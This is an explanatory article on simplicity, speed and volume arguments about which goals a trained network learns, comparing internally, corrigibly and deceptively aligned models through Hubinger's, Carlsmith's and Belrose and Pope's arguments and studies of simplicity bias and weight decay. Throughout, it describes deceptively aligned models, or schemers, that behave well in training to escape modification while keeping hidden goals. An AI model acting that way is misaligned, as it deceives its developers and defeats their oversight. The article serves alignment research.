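# Simplicity, speed and volume arguments about learned goals: where their predictions differ and whether experiments can tell them apart

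## What do the simplicity, speed and volume arguments say about learned goals?

AI safety researchers use simplicity, speed and volume arguments to predict which goal a neural network will learn when its training data fit several goals equally well. The simplicity argument is that training favours the solution with the shortest description. The speed argument is that training favours the solution that needs the least computation when the network runs. The volume argument is that training favours the solution, or class of solutions, that the largest share of the network's possible parameter settings would produce. Researchers use these arguments to judge how likely a capable system is to behave well in training in order to pursue a goal its developers never intended.

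A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Most of them are weights, which multiply the signals passing through the network. To train the network, developers run it on examples, compute a loss that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This is gradient descent. Developers usually estimate each adjustment from a small random batch of examples, which is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. In reinforcement learning, they score the network's behaviour with a reward and train the network to increase it.

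Many developers add weight decay, a rule that shrinks the weights at every step. If w stands for the weights, L for the loss, η for the step size and λ for the strength of the decay, one step of plain gradient descent with weight decay is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

where ∇L(w) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A weight keeps its size only as long as the data keep pushing it back up. Among settings that fit the data about equally well, decay therefore moves the network towards those with a small weight norm, for instance a small sum of squared weights.

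### Why the training data do not settle the goal

Suppose a developer trains a network to tell red shapes of one kind from blue shapes of another, then tests it on the same shapes with the colours swapped. The network could sort by colour or by shape, and both rules earn a perfect score in training. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, credits this example to Ajeya Cotra and reports that networks consistently sort by colour. The training score cannot explain this preference, so it must come from inductive bias, which is whatever makes training pick one solution over others that fit the training data equally well.

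A network with two weights shows how weight decay can act as such a bias. The network outputs w₁c + w₂s, where c is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and s is +1 for the first shape and −1 for the second. The target is +1 for the first class and −1 for the second. In the training data c and s always agree, so every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits perfectly. The pair (1, 0) sorts by colour and (0, 1) by shape, and each has a squared norm of 1. The even split (½, ½) has a squared norm of only ½, so weight decay leads to roughly that pair, with a small loss of fit. When the colours are swapped, so that c and s disagree, that network outputs 0, which favours neither class. If the colour signal is three times as strong, so that c is +3 or −3, the smallest weights that fit are 0.3 for colour and 0.1 for shape, and on swapped colours the output follows the colour. The result of weight decay here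 depends on the strength of each signal in the input, not on how short each rule is to state.

Goals raise the same problem. Hubinger's example is an agent in the video game CoinRun that earned its reward by reaching a gold coin. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right. Moving the coin around in training fixes this mistake. It is harder to say what happens once developers have made every fix of this kind.

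### Three models that behave alike

Hubinger therefore assumes that the developers can do as much adversarial training as they like, choosing training cases to expose wrong goals. Every model that survives understands exactly what the developers want and does it throughout training. Three classes of model still fit that description. He compares them to three people who all follow the Bible faithfully, an analogy due to Buck Shlegeris.

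An internally aligned model has the complete goal in its weights. Hubinger compares it to Jesus Christ, who on the Christian account shares God's own values. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to the goal in its weights, and it works out the content from what it knows about the world. Hubinger compares it to Martin Luther, who wants to do whatever the Bible turns out to require, and to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees after hatching, which is usually its mother. A deceptively aligned model has some long-term goal of its own, and it complies in training because compliance keeps it from being changed before it can act on that goal. Hubinger compares it to Blaise Pascal, who has other interests but obeys for fear of hell. Other writers call such a model a schemer.

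Hubinger thought that which of them training produces depends on path dependence, the degree to which the final model depends on the route training took. As evidence of high path dependence, he cited researchers who fine-tuned the language model BERT several times on identical data and got models that performed alike on the training task but very differently on related ones. For low path dependence, he cited grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic does badly for a long time and then settles on the exact algorithm. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence and treated the two as ends of a continuum.

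If the route matters much, the classes should be compared by how many changes lead to each and how much each change improves performance. Early in training the model acquires rough proxies for the goal, such as "go right", and learns more about the world. To become internally aligned, it would need perfect proxies before it understood that it was in training. Hubinger thinks that order unlikely, because refining a proxy brings diminishing returns while knowledge of the world keeps improving performance. Corrigible alignment doesn't depend on that order, but gradient descent must get the pointer exactly right, and each slightly wrong pointer (to the first thing seen, say, instead of the mother) lowers performance until further training corrects it. The deceptive route needs one short change, which turns the existing proxies into long-term goals. The model then concludes from its own planning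 that it should do whatever training rewards, and it immediately uses everything it knows about the developers' wishes to perform better. After that, the training signal no longer affects the content of its goal, since any long-term goal would produce the same behaviour, though Hubinger makes an exception for regularisation, the family of training rules that includes weight decay.

This account depends on marginal gains along the path training takes. The simplicity and speed arguments proper apply instead when training reaches much the same solution whatever the path.

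### Shortest to specify, slower to run

By simplicity Hubinger means the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that the weights implement. The formal counterpart is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function on a chosen reference machine (the choice affects the answer). He splits a model into a world model, a procedure that searches for ways to reach a goal, and the goal itself. Roughly, then,

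K(model) ≈ K(world model) + K(search procedure) + K(goal).

All three classes of model need the same knowledge and planning ability, so their description lengths differ only in the part that specifies the goal. The internally aligned model has to encode the whole training goal, and the corrigibly aligned model has to encode the shortest pointer that always leads to it. The deceptively aligned model needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, such as making gold coins or paperclips. A more complicated training goal doesn't lengthen the deceptive model's description, so beyond some level of complication that description must be the shortest of the three.

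An audience member objected that a deceptive model must be more complex, because it needs a model of the training process as well as its own goal. Hubinger replied by distinguishing the weights from the activations, the temporary numbers a network computes for each input. He argued that every class of model needs to understand the training process. The deceptive model also has to work out, from its goal and that understanding, that it should behave as training rewards. It can do this each time it runs, so the result is stored in the activations and not in the weights. This takes extra computation but doesn't lengthen the model's description.

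Hubinger says the deceptive model does worst on speed. The internally aligned model acts on its goal directly and the corrigibly aligned one only has to follow its pointer, while the deceptive one must first reason its way to compliance. His definition of speed combines how much computation a model needs with how long it takes. In a neural network, the total number of operations (circuit size) and the number of serial steps (depth) can vary separately, so a few extra steps of reasoning might use much of the available depth while adding little to circuit size.

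He took little comfort from the concession, because he concluded that pressure for speed makes models worse and that developers will move away from it. Developers build large models because more computation lets the models find simpler algorithms, and the double descent curves he showed for a translation task suggest that the smallest network that just fits its data tends to generalise worst. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the number of parameters, which is at best a stand-in for total operations and a poor guide to depth. He also allowed that a bias towards low average computation might do some good, since a model under pressure to finish each input quickly would have no reason to scheme on the easy ones.

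The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, agrees that a schemer benefits from having a simpler goal and is penalized for its extra reasoning, but he guesses that the penalty substantially outweighs the benefit. Schemers and non-schemers alike must represent concepts such as honesty, reward and human values in detail, so a schemer can be simpler only in the part of the model that points to one of these concepts as the thing to pursue. Developers might also increase the penalty on purpose, for example by putting models under more time pressure. He still puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better than human-level model that understands its own situation and whose developers use standard methods.

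### Counting goals

Hubinger's talk also contains a rougher argument. There is essentially one way to be Christ. There are several ways to be Luther, since one can point to the Bible through different copies and readings, and enormously many ways to be Pascal, who may care about anything. The more members a class has, the fewer bits it takes to single one out, so the Pascals should be the most likely.

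Carlsmith gives this counting argument a strict and a hazy form. In the strict form, non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a very wide range of long-term goals would lead a model to scheme and so earn high reward. There are therefore more high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers, so other things equal SGD will probably select a schemer. Carlsmith doubts this last step. It holds if SGD picks uniformly at random among individual models, but he sees no good reason to think it does when the two classes differ in ways that may matter to training. Suppose we want to guess where Bob ate, and his town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is little help. If we don't know his taste, dividing the odds evenly among cuisines seems as natural as dividing them evenly among restaurants.

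Selection can also outweigh a very lopsided count. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If one step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 such steps cancel that advantage, and large training runs have far more steps than that. He made up the ratio, and the example shows only that a large ratio isn't enough by itself to conclude that training will produce a schemer.

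Carlsmith holds the hazy version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so without a strong story about why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal. Its informality also makes it hard to refute, because no ratio or distribution follows from it.

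### From a count of goals to a volume of parameters

Carlsmith notes that the space of possible goals seems infinite, so saying that one kind of goal takes up more of it requires a measure, a rule for how much each region counts. One candidate is based on the network's weights, since training adjusts those rather than goals. Let V(f) be the probability that a network computes a given function f when all its weights are drawn at random from the distribution developers use to initialise it, usually a bell curve. V(f) is then the share of parameter space that f occupies, weighted by that distribution. If every draw that fails to fit the training data is discarded, the chance of ending with a function f that does fit is V(f) divided by the summed V of all functions that fit.

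Hubinger cites work by Mingard and colleagues that compares this procedure with real training. They estimated how likely a given solution was under random draws that happened to perform well and under gradient descent, and the two probabilities were fairly similar. He reads this as support for low path dependence. It is also the basis for a volume argument, because it suggests that gradient descent finds solutions roughly in proportion to their share of parameter space.

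We can learn little about those shares by counting goals. Suppose a thousand scheming goals each arise from one weight setting in 10^12, and a single honest goal arises from one in 10^6. The scheming goals outnumber the honest one by a thousand to one, but together they take up only 10^−9 of the space. The honest goal takes up 10^−6, so volume favours honesty by a thousand to one.

If programs are written as strings of N bits, the volume and simplicity arguments favor the same programs. A program that needs K bits leaves the other N − K free to take any value, so it accounts for a share 2^−K of all strings, and the shortest programs fill the most space. For this reason, a commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, called the counting and simplicity arguments two sides of the same coin. This is right for bit strings, but a network's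 weights are not a program of this kind, and experiments are needed to find out whether they behave like one.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post of May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to show that the choice of space matters even in elementary geometry. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. A commenter replied that a real network removes the ambiguity, since one can count over all possible weight values in a fixed number format, and that friendly systems would still be a vanishing fraction of the capable ones. The author thought this was a more reasonable place to start, but replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would yield a creature as clever as a mouse would give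 it legs, yet evolution repeatedly produces legs.

### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope attack the counting argument by applying it to a question whose answer is known, whether trained networks generalise or overfit. A network must compute a fairly specific function to generalise, whereas one that overfits by memorising its training examples can do almost anything on new inputs. There are more overfitting functions, so by the counting argument SGD should produce overfitting.

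They calculated this for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums. The training set held 992 problems, and about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions get all of them right. The fraction of those functions that also get more than half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet the trained network generalised. Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but fail on held-out data, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain this. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to behave this way and found them close in parameter space to networks that generalise well. In one experiment, the networks trained to fail scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%.

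Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give equal probability to every outcome when nothing favours any of them. They reject the rule in general and think it fails for goals in particular, because they regard an AI's goal as a summary of its behaviour, not a separate thing inside the machine that was drawn from a list. They also reject the hazy version of the argument, since one could say just as hazily that there are lots of ways to overfit. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

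Carlsmith replied that it was reasonable to give overfitting real weight before anyone had checked whether networks overfit. If a town is full of cinemas, you might guess that Bob went to one last week. If he went golfing instead, the guess was wrong, but it still makes sense to consider the number of Chinese restaurants when guessing where he ate. Networks' success at generalising might also be evidence that training disfavours schemers in particular, but that argument needs a property that generalising networks have and schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but Hubinger argues that schemers are simple too.

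Hubinger replied that his counts had always been of parameterisations, the many weight settings or programs that implement a function, and he agreed that counting functions directly goes wrong. The addition example relies on counting functions, so it refutes a strict counting argument over functions but not the volume argument. The volume argument still has very little support, because Hubinger also granted that researchers do not understand parameter space well enough to carry out the count there. The claim that there are "more Pascals" is therefore a guess about volume until someone can do that count.

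### Two ways a property can matter

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways that an advantage in simplicity or speed could affect which model training selects. First, the property may contribute to reward. A schemer with a simpler goal stores it in fewer parameters, and the network can use the spare ones to perform better, so training selects the schemer for its performance alone. Second, the property may be an extra criterion that training applies in addition to reward, so that training selects the simpler of two models that earn the same reward. Inductive biases are extra criteria, and a strong one can make training settle on a model that does slightly worse on the training data. Weight decay is an extra criterion that developers add by hand.

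Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that comparing rewards with the bias held fixed and comparing biases with the reward held fixed are dual views of one question. Carlsmith was not convinced. He gave the example of a buyer who hunts hard for the cheapest house and also has some obscure tastes, and said he would predict the purchase from the price.

The two readings predict different results when a developer changes the network. If a short description helps only by freeing parameters, the advantage should fade in a network with parameters to spare, and a schemer's extra reasoning should be only a small disadvantage once there are layers to spare. If training favours short or fast solutions for their own sake, the advantage should persist at equal reward, however large the network. If an argument's supporters can switch readings after seeing the result, the argument makes no prediction. Supporters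 of each of the three arguments therefore need to say in advance which results would count against it in a network with stronger weight decay, fewer layers, a longer training run or more parameters.

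## When do the three measures favour different solutions?

A prior gives each possible solution a probability before anyone looks at the training data. The simplicity, speed and volume arguments each correspond to a different prior. The differences between these priors matter because the data cannot change the odds between solutions that fit it perfectly. Bayes' rule gives probability zero to any solution that makes a mistake on the data and multiplies the probabilities of all the others by the same factor.

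### Length, running time and volume

The simplicity prior gives a solution f a probability proportional to 2^(−K(f)), where

K(f) = min { |p| : U(p) = f }.

Here |p| is the length of a program p in bits, and U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can simulate any other. Each extra bit halves the probability, so a solution whose shortest program is 10 bits shorter starts out 1,024 times as likely. By Leonid Levin's coding theorem, this prior is, up to a constant factor, the probability 2^(−K(x)) that U prints x when given random bits as its program, as Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) explain in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*. The constant depends on the choice of U, and Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that any prior is a simplicity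 prior under some description language.

Levin also proposed Kt, a complexity measure that includes running time. It is the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t(p) over all programs p that produce the output, where t(p) is p's running time. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) turns this into a prior by summing 2^(−|p|)/t(p) over those programs. Dividing by t(p) is the same as adding log₂ t(p) bits to the program's length, so doubling a program's running time halves its weight, just as adding one bit to its length does.

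Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier speed prior comes from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, every program p of at most i bits runs for 2^(i−|p|) instructions, and each phase counts for half as much as the one before. Filan and colleagues prove that this prior gives each program the weight 2^(−2|p|)/t(p), up to a constant factor. The prior counts length twice and the logarithm of the running time once, so speed matters even less relative to length than it does under Kt.

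Both priors measure time on a machine that performs one operation after another, so the number of serial steps equals the total number of operations. The two counts differ in a neural network, and the example below uses serial steps.

A harsher speed penalty adds c bits for every step, so a solution that takes t steps has probability proportional to 2^(−K−ct). Developers would impose roughly this penalty by subtracting a fixed amount of reward for each step of reasoning. Going from 20 steps to 30 adds about 0.6 bits under Kt and 10c bits under the linear penalty.

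The volume measure, V(f), doesn't refer to programs at all. With P for the distribution from which developers draw the initial weights w, the definition in the previous section becomes

V(f) = ∫ 1[the network with weights w computes f] P(w) dw.

The bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The volume of a class of solutions is the sum of the volumes of its members.

### An example with invented numbers

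The numbers in this table are invented and show only how the measures work. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for the internally, corrigibly and deceptively aligned models of the previous section. The internal and corrigible classes have one version each, while the deceptive class has 2^45, one for each long-term goal. The table gives K for the shortest deceptive version.

| | Internal | Corrigible | Deceptive |
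|---|---|---|---|
| K, in bits | 300 | 240 | 200 |
| Serial steps t | 20 | 22 | 30 |
| Volume of the class | 2^−310 | 2^−250 | 2^45 × 2^−300 = 2^−255 |
| K + log₂ t | 304.3 | 244.5 | 204.9 |
| K + ct, with c = 1 | 320 | 262 | 230 |
| K + ct, with c = 10 | 500 | 460 | 500 |
| K + ct, with c = 40 | 1,100 | 1,120 | 1,400 |

Simplicity favours the deceptive model, which is 40 bits shorter than the corrigible one and so about a trillion times as likely. This compares only the simplest member of each class, as Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* does. Counting the other deceptive versions would increase the ratio.

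Volume favours the corrigible model by 32 to 1, because there are 2^45 deceptive versions and each has 1/2^50 of the corrigible model's volume.

The logarithmic speed prior does not change the simplicity ranking. The deceptive model's eight extra steps reduce its 40-bit lead by less than half a bit, and it would have to run for about 24 trillion steps to lose the lead. Under Schmidhuber's version, which counts length twice, the lead is nearly 80 bits.

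With a linear penalty the winner depends on c, so knowing only that training favours fast solutions is not enough to tell which of the three models it favours. The deceptive and corrigible models tie when 200 + 30c = 240 + 22c, which gives c = 5. The corrigible and internal models tie when 240 + 22c = 300 + 20c, which gives c = 30. The deceptive model therefore wins below 5 bits per step, the corrigible one between 5 and 30, and the internal one above 30.

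### Why short programs tend to have large volumes

In the example simplicity and volume disagree, but there are good reasons to expect them to agree often. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that the volume of a function in a neural network obeys an upper bound,

V(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

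where K̃ is a computable estimate of K, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. No program can compute K itself, so they estimate it with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is based on a standard method of file compression and gives a low value to a string that repeats itself.

Such a bound can be derived by using the network to describe a function. Suppose a short program can specify the architecture and the distribution of random weights. Then f can be described by that program and a code word that picks it out from all the functions the network can compute. An efficient code gives shorter words to functions that random weights produce more often, so the word for f needs about log₂(1/V(f)) bits. A function with a large volume therefore always has a short description.

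In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith worries that this makes the result trivial, since the same reasoning applies to any distribution over parameters. He is right about that, but the description of f includes the program that specifies the network. If that program were very long, f could have a large volume and still be complex. The bound is informative only when the network is much simpler to specify than the functions it computes, which Valle Pérez and colleagues list among its conditions. Carlsmith finds the experiments more substantive because they measure complexity independently of the distribution over parameters.

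The bound would hold even if every function had the same volume, in which case simplicity would predict nothing, so Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the volumes directly. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. With 128 possible inputs, there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions, and the network could express almost all of them. They drew up to 10^10 random parameter settings and counted how often each function came up. With equal volumes, even one repeat would have been extremely unlikely, but some functions came up many times, and all of the frequent ones had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Measuring complexity by the size of the smallest logical formula for the function gave a similar correlation. They estimate that the volumes span 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated from a curve that fits the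 frequent functions, because a sample of 10^10 is too small to measure probabilities much below one in 10^10.

They also tried a larger network that classifies images. They drew its parameters at random, recorded the labels it gave to 1,000 small photographs, and estimated the probability of each labelling. More probable labellings were again simpler, by a different measure of complexity.

Theoretical work on very wide networks supports the idea that functions needing few neurons have large volumes. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a wide network whose weights have moved little from their random distribution can be replaced by a small one. Keeping a limited number of the neurons that produce the output and redrawing the rest at random barely changes the output on any input. Conversely, if a small network can compute a function, random weights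 in a wide network come close to that function with appreciable probability, because the spare neurons can take almost any values without spoiling the result. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives another link between weights and programs by connecting the weight norm to K.

### How initialisation changes the bias

The strength of the bias towards simple functions depends on how developers choose the initial weights. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues used this to vary the bias while keeping the rest of the network fixed. They took the same set of 7-input functions and a network with 10 layers of 40 neurons, each applying the S-shaped function tanh to its input. They drew the initial weights from a bell curve and varied its standard deviation from 1 to 8. Larger initial weights push such networks into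 a regime that physicists call chaotic, where the bias is weaker. The same change made almost no difference in a network of ReLU neurons, which pass positive signals on unchanged and block negative ones.

They then trained the tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the network with the large initial weights generalised much worse. The function it learned most often was usually more complex than the target, while the network with small initial weights usually learned one simpler than the target. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

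Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakly biased network gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average volume. This was not enough to make simple functions dominate, because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's volume shrinks as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and a random draw is about as likely to produce a simple function as a complex one. This is nearly what they found with small initial weights. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), describes the bias as exactly counteracting the growth in the number of functions. With large initial weights, each complex function was still very unlikely, but together the complex functions took up most of the volume.

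In the invented example, the volume ranking also depends on both the number of versions and the volume of each. Suppose a different initialisation multiplied the volume of every deceptive version by 64, from 2^−300 to 2^−294, and left the corrigible model's volume unchanged. The deceptive class would then have a volume of 2^−249, twice the corrigible model's. K would stay the same because it doesn't depend on the initialisation.

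All of this concerns random draws, but developers train networks with gradient descent. Mingard's 2021 comparison, which Hubinger cited, found the two similar across many datasets and architectures. For the 7-input functions, Mingard and colleagues predicted the results of training by multiplying the random-draw prior by a term for how well functions of each complexity fit the data, and this captured the main trends. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object that the 2021 argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks, and doesn't carry over directly to finite ones. Their tests of volume against gradient descent gave mixed results that depended on the amount of training data.

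### Simple functions with tiny volumes

The bound is only an upper limit on volume, so a solution with a large volume must have a short description, but one with a short description can still have a small volume. In the invented example, the shortest deceptive program has 200 bits, so with a = 1 and b = 0 its volume could be as large as 2^−200. Its actual volume is 2^−300, which the bound also allows. At the upper limit, its volume would have been 2^50 times that of the corrigible model.

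Such a gap cannot arise on a universal machine, because the shortest program for x by itself gives x a probability of at least 2^−K(x). Alaskandarani and Dingle point out that a more limited system may be unable to run that program or any other short program for x, in which case the probability of x can be tiny or even zero. A neural network with a fixed number of layers is one such limited system. A very short program can repeat one short instruction a thousand times, but an ordinary network with twenty layers may need a large number of separate weights, each with a suitable value, to do the same work.

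Researchers have found simple outputs with tiny probabilities in almost every system they have examined. Alaskandarani and Dingle plotted probability against complexity for a very simple computing device, economic time series from the World Bank, predicted shapes of RNA molecules and random polynomial curves. In all four, many outputs lay far below the bound. Taking more samples would not remove this pattern, since it also appears in systems where researchers have tried every possible input. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) treats having many simple but improbable outputs as a signature of simplicity bias.

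Most random draws nevertheless produce outputs close to the bound, because those outputs have most of the total probability. Simplicity is therefore a better guide to what a random draw will produce than to the probability of an output picked in advance. Alaskandarani and Dingle tested both by guessing that the simpler of two outputs is more probable, a rule that would be right half the time by chance. When they drew the outputs according to their probabilities, the rule was right in 78% to 82% of cases. When every output had an equal chance of being picked, it was right in 63% of cases for the computing device, the only one of the four they had sampled thoroughly.

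The question about deceptive models is more like the harder test, because Hubinger starts by describing a kind of model and then argues that it has a short program. Nobody has drawn a deceptive model at random and then examined its complexity. Even if Hubinger is right, someone would still have to show that a network can easily implement that program before concluding that deceptive models have a large volume.

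### Is volume a rival to simplicity?

Pakman and colleagues regard volume as a consequence of simplicity bias, not a competing explanation. They address the hypothesis that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that don't. They argue that as a basic explanation this is either a tautology or ill-defined, because whether a solution generalises well depends on the data used to test it. A bias towards simple functions, by contrast, is a property of the network and its random weights, so it doesn't depend on the choice of test.

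The guess and check procedure draws random weights until the network fits the training data. If a random draw computes the target function with probability q, the procedure needs at most about 1/q draws on average. It therefore behaves like a learner that chooses from a list of about 1/q functions. In standard learning theory, the number of examples such a learner needs grows with log(1/q). When a network has many redundant parameters, simple targets have a large q, so the procedure finds them quickly and generalises well from few examples.

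This explains convincingly why random networks generalise, but it is a weaker reason to drop volume as a separate measure, because the simplicity bias in these experiments is a fact about volumes. Researchers draw random weights, record how often each function comes up, and find that the frequent functions are simple. If K and V disagree about some function, as they do for the deceptive model in the example, V determines how often random draws produce it. The objection that volume is ill-defined is also weaker for goals, since whether a model complies because it wants to or because it's waiting for an opportunity doesn't depend on the choice of test set. However, nobody yet knows how to sort randomly drawn networks by their reason for complying.

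### The cost of finding the training goal

The deceptive model's advantage in simplicity depends on Hubinger's assumption that its description contains only a world model, a search procedure and a very short goal. Robert Kirk, commenting on Hubinger's talk, objected that the model also needs a pointer to the training goal, because to behave well in training it has to identify that goal within its world model and plan to satisfy it. If the pointer takes extra bits, Kirk argues, the deceptive model is longer than Hubinger assumes. If the world model already includes the pointer, an internally aligned model can use it too, and its goal should then be about as short as the deceptive model's.

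Suppose the pointer in the invented example adds d bits to the deceptive model, making its length 200 + d. The deceptive model is then simpler than the corrigible model only if d is less than 40, and beats it under the logarithmic speed prior only if d is less than about 39.6. Under the linear penalty, the corrigible model overtakes the deceptive model at c = (40 − d)/8 instead of c = 5. With d = 20 this happens at 2.5 bits per step, and with d = 50 the corrigible model wins from c = 0 until c reaches 30.

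Volume needs no such correction because V is measured for the whole network. A correctly measured volume of 2^−300 for each deceptive version already accounts for the pointer. K calculated by adding up parts can be wrong if the list of parts is incomplete.

If Hubinger is right that the model works out what training rewards each time it runs, d is close to zero and the model takes longer to run instead. If finding the training goal took five more steps, the deceptive model would need 35 steps instead of 30. The simplicity ranking would stay the same and the comparison under the logarithmic prior would barely change, but under a linear penalty the corrigible model would overtake the deceptive one at about 3 bits per step instead of 5.

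Carlsmith's argument that a goal only has to point to a concept every model already has is harder for Hubinger to answer, because it removes most of the difference between the classes. Carlsmith tries to estimate how much would be left. If the world model contains 2^50 concepts, an average pointer needs at most 50 bits, since 50 bits are enough to give each concept its own label. If one parameter stores one bit, the simplest scheming goal could therefore save about 50 parameters in a model that may have a trillion. He adds that a schemer may need extra parameters for its strategic reasoning, which would reduce the saving further.

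He also describes a hypothetical case where a difference remains, in which the model stores its concepts in a numbered list with the simple ones first. Pointing to entry 15 takes about 4 bits and pointing to entry 125,355 takes about 17. A schemer can have any long-term goal, so training can choose the earliest suitable entry, whereas a model that shares its developers' goals has to point to one particular entry. With a gap of 13 bits and the same numbers of steps as in the table, the corrigible model would overtake the deceptive one at about 1.6 bits per step.

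How much a gap of that size matters depends on how training favours simplicity. If training picked models in proportion to 2^−K, 13 bits would make the deceptive model about 8,000 times as likely as the corrigible one. If a short description helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, as Carlsmith finds most plausible, 13 parameters out of a trillion would make almost no difference. Carlsmith also notes that if training selects very hard for short goals and the route it takes doesn't matter, it should produce schemers with the shortest possible long-term goal, even one that never came up in training. An agent that spent its training collecting gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, if that were the shortest goal to state. He doubts this would happen, and the usual stories about schemers give them goals with some connection to their training.

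## What does stronger weight decay favour?

Weight decay is an easy inductive bias for a developer to change, because a single number controls its strength. The three arguments interpret the effect of raising that number differently. Supporters of the simplicity argument can treat a small weight norm as a sign of a short program, and supporters of the speed argument can treat it as a sign of a computation with few steps. In the volume argument, stronger decay makes the parts of parameter space near zero count for more.

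For plain gradient descent, the decay rule given earlier amounts to adding a penalty to the loss, so that training minimises

L(w) + (α/2)‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α is the strength of the decay. Of two solutions that fit the training data equally well, the one that needs a smaller norm has the lower total for every positive α. Doubling α doubles its lead but cannot reverse it. If training always reached the minimum, stronger decay would never change the order of solutions that tie on the training data, as Hubinger assumes his three classes of model do.

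Stronger decay can still matter in practice. It may favour a crude rule such as "go right" over an exact one, because the smaller norm outweighs the loss of accuracy. Real training also stops before it reaches the minimum and has other biases, so the strength of the decay may determine how close the network gets to the minimum.

### Short programs in looped networks

In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat proves a link between the weight norm and K for looped transformers. The transformer is the design behind current language models. A looped one applies the same layers again and again until it halts, and its working memory grows by one position at each step. This lets it run any program, unlike an ordinary network. Musat also assumes constant precision, meaning that every weight is a multiple of some smallest step δ and none exceeds a fixed maximum. Then,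 for functions f of growing complexity,

min Σ|wᵢ|^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where the minimum is over all weights that make the network compute f, and the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. With p = 2, the sum is the one that weight decay shrinks.

The logarithm appears because most of the information is in which weights are non-zero. A weight that can take only a few values stores only a few bits in its value, but its position can store more. There are about 2^80,800 ways to choose which 10,000 weights are non-zero in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, so the positions store about 8 bits per non-zero weight. This number of bits grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

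One direction of the proof turns a network into a program. Let N be the network's norm divided by δ^p. Each non-zero weight contributes at least 1 to N, so there are at most N of them. After deleting every neuron whose incoming weights are all zero, one can list the remaining non-zero weights using log₂ N bits each for their columns, plus a total number of bits proportional to N for their rows and values. A program of fixed length can read this list and run the network. K(f) is therefore at most about N log₂ N, so N cannot be much smaller than K(f)/log₂ K(f).

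Musat stores an n-bit program in a network as a pattern of non-zero entries in a square matrix with about n/(log₂ n)² rows. The number of non-zero entries is chosen to allow at least 2^n patterns, so that every n-bit program can have its own. The network reads the pattern with two counters, one for the row and one for the column, and another fixed set of weights simulates a universal Turing machine that runs the program. For long programs, nearly all of the norm comes from the pattern, which has about n/log₂ n non-zero entries.

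The convergence is slow. For a program of a million bits, n/log₂ n is about 50,000, but this recipe uses about 375,000 non-zero weights. The theorem also determines only a ratio, so it can't be used to tell which of two models has the smaller norm when their descriptions are billions of bits long and differ by 13 bits, as in Carlsmith's numbered-list example. It supports a broad preference for short programs, but the argument about schemers depends on small differences between nearly identical models.

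Musat also asks how strong the decay must be for training to pick the solution that the simplicity prior would pick. Let ℓ(f) be the number of bits needed to describe the training data given f. The prior favours the solution f* with the smallest total ℓ(f) + K(f), while training with decay minimises ℓ(f) plus λ times the smallest norm that computes f. The two totals come out nearly equal for very complex tasks if

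λ ~ δ^(−p) log₂(ℓ(f*) + K(f*)).

The logarithm in λ cancels the one in the norm, so a bit of program adds as much to the loss as a bit of error on the data. With δ = 1, λ should be about 20 for a total of a million bits and about 30 for a billion. At twice the calibrated strength, training would favour a program that is one bit shorter even if it added almost two bits of error. Stronger decay therefore favours shorter programs, but past a certain point those programs fit the data less well.

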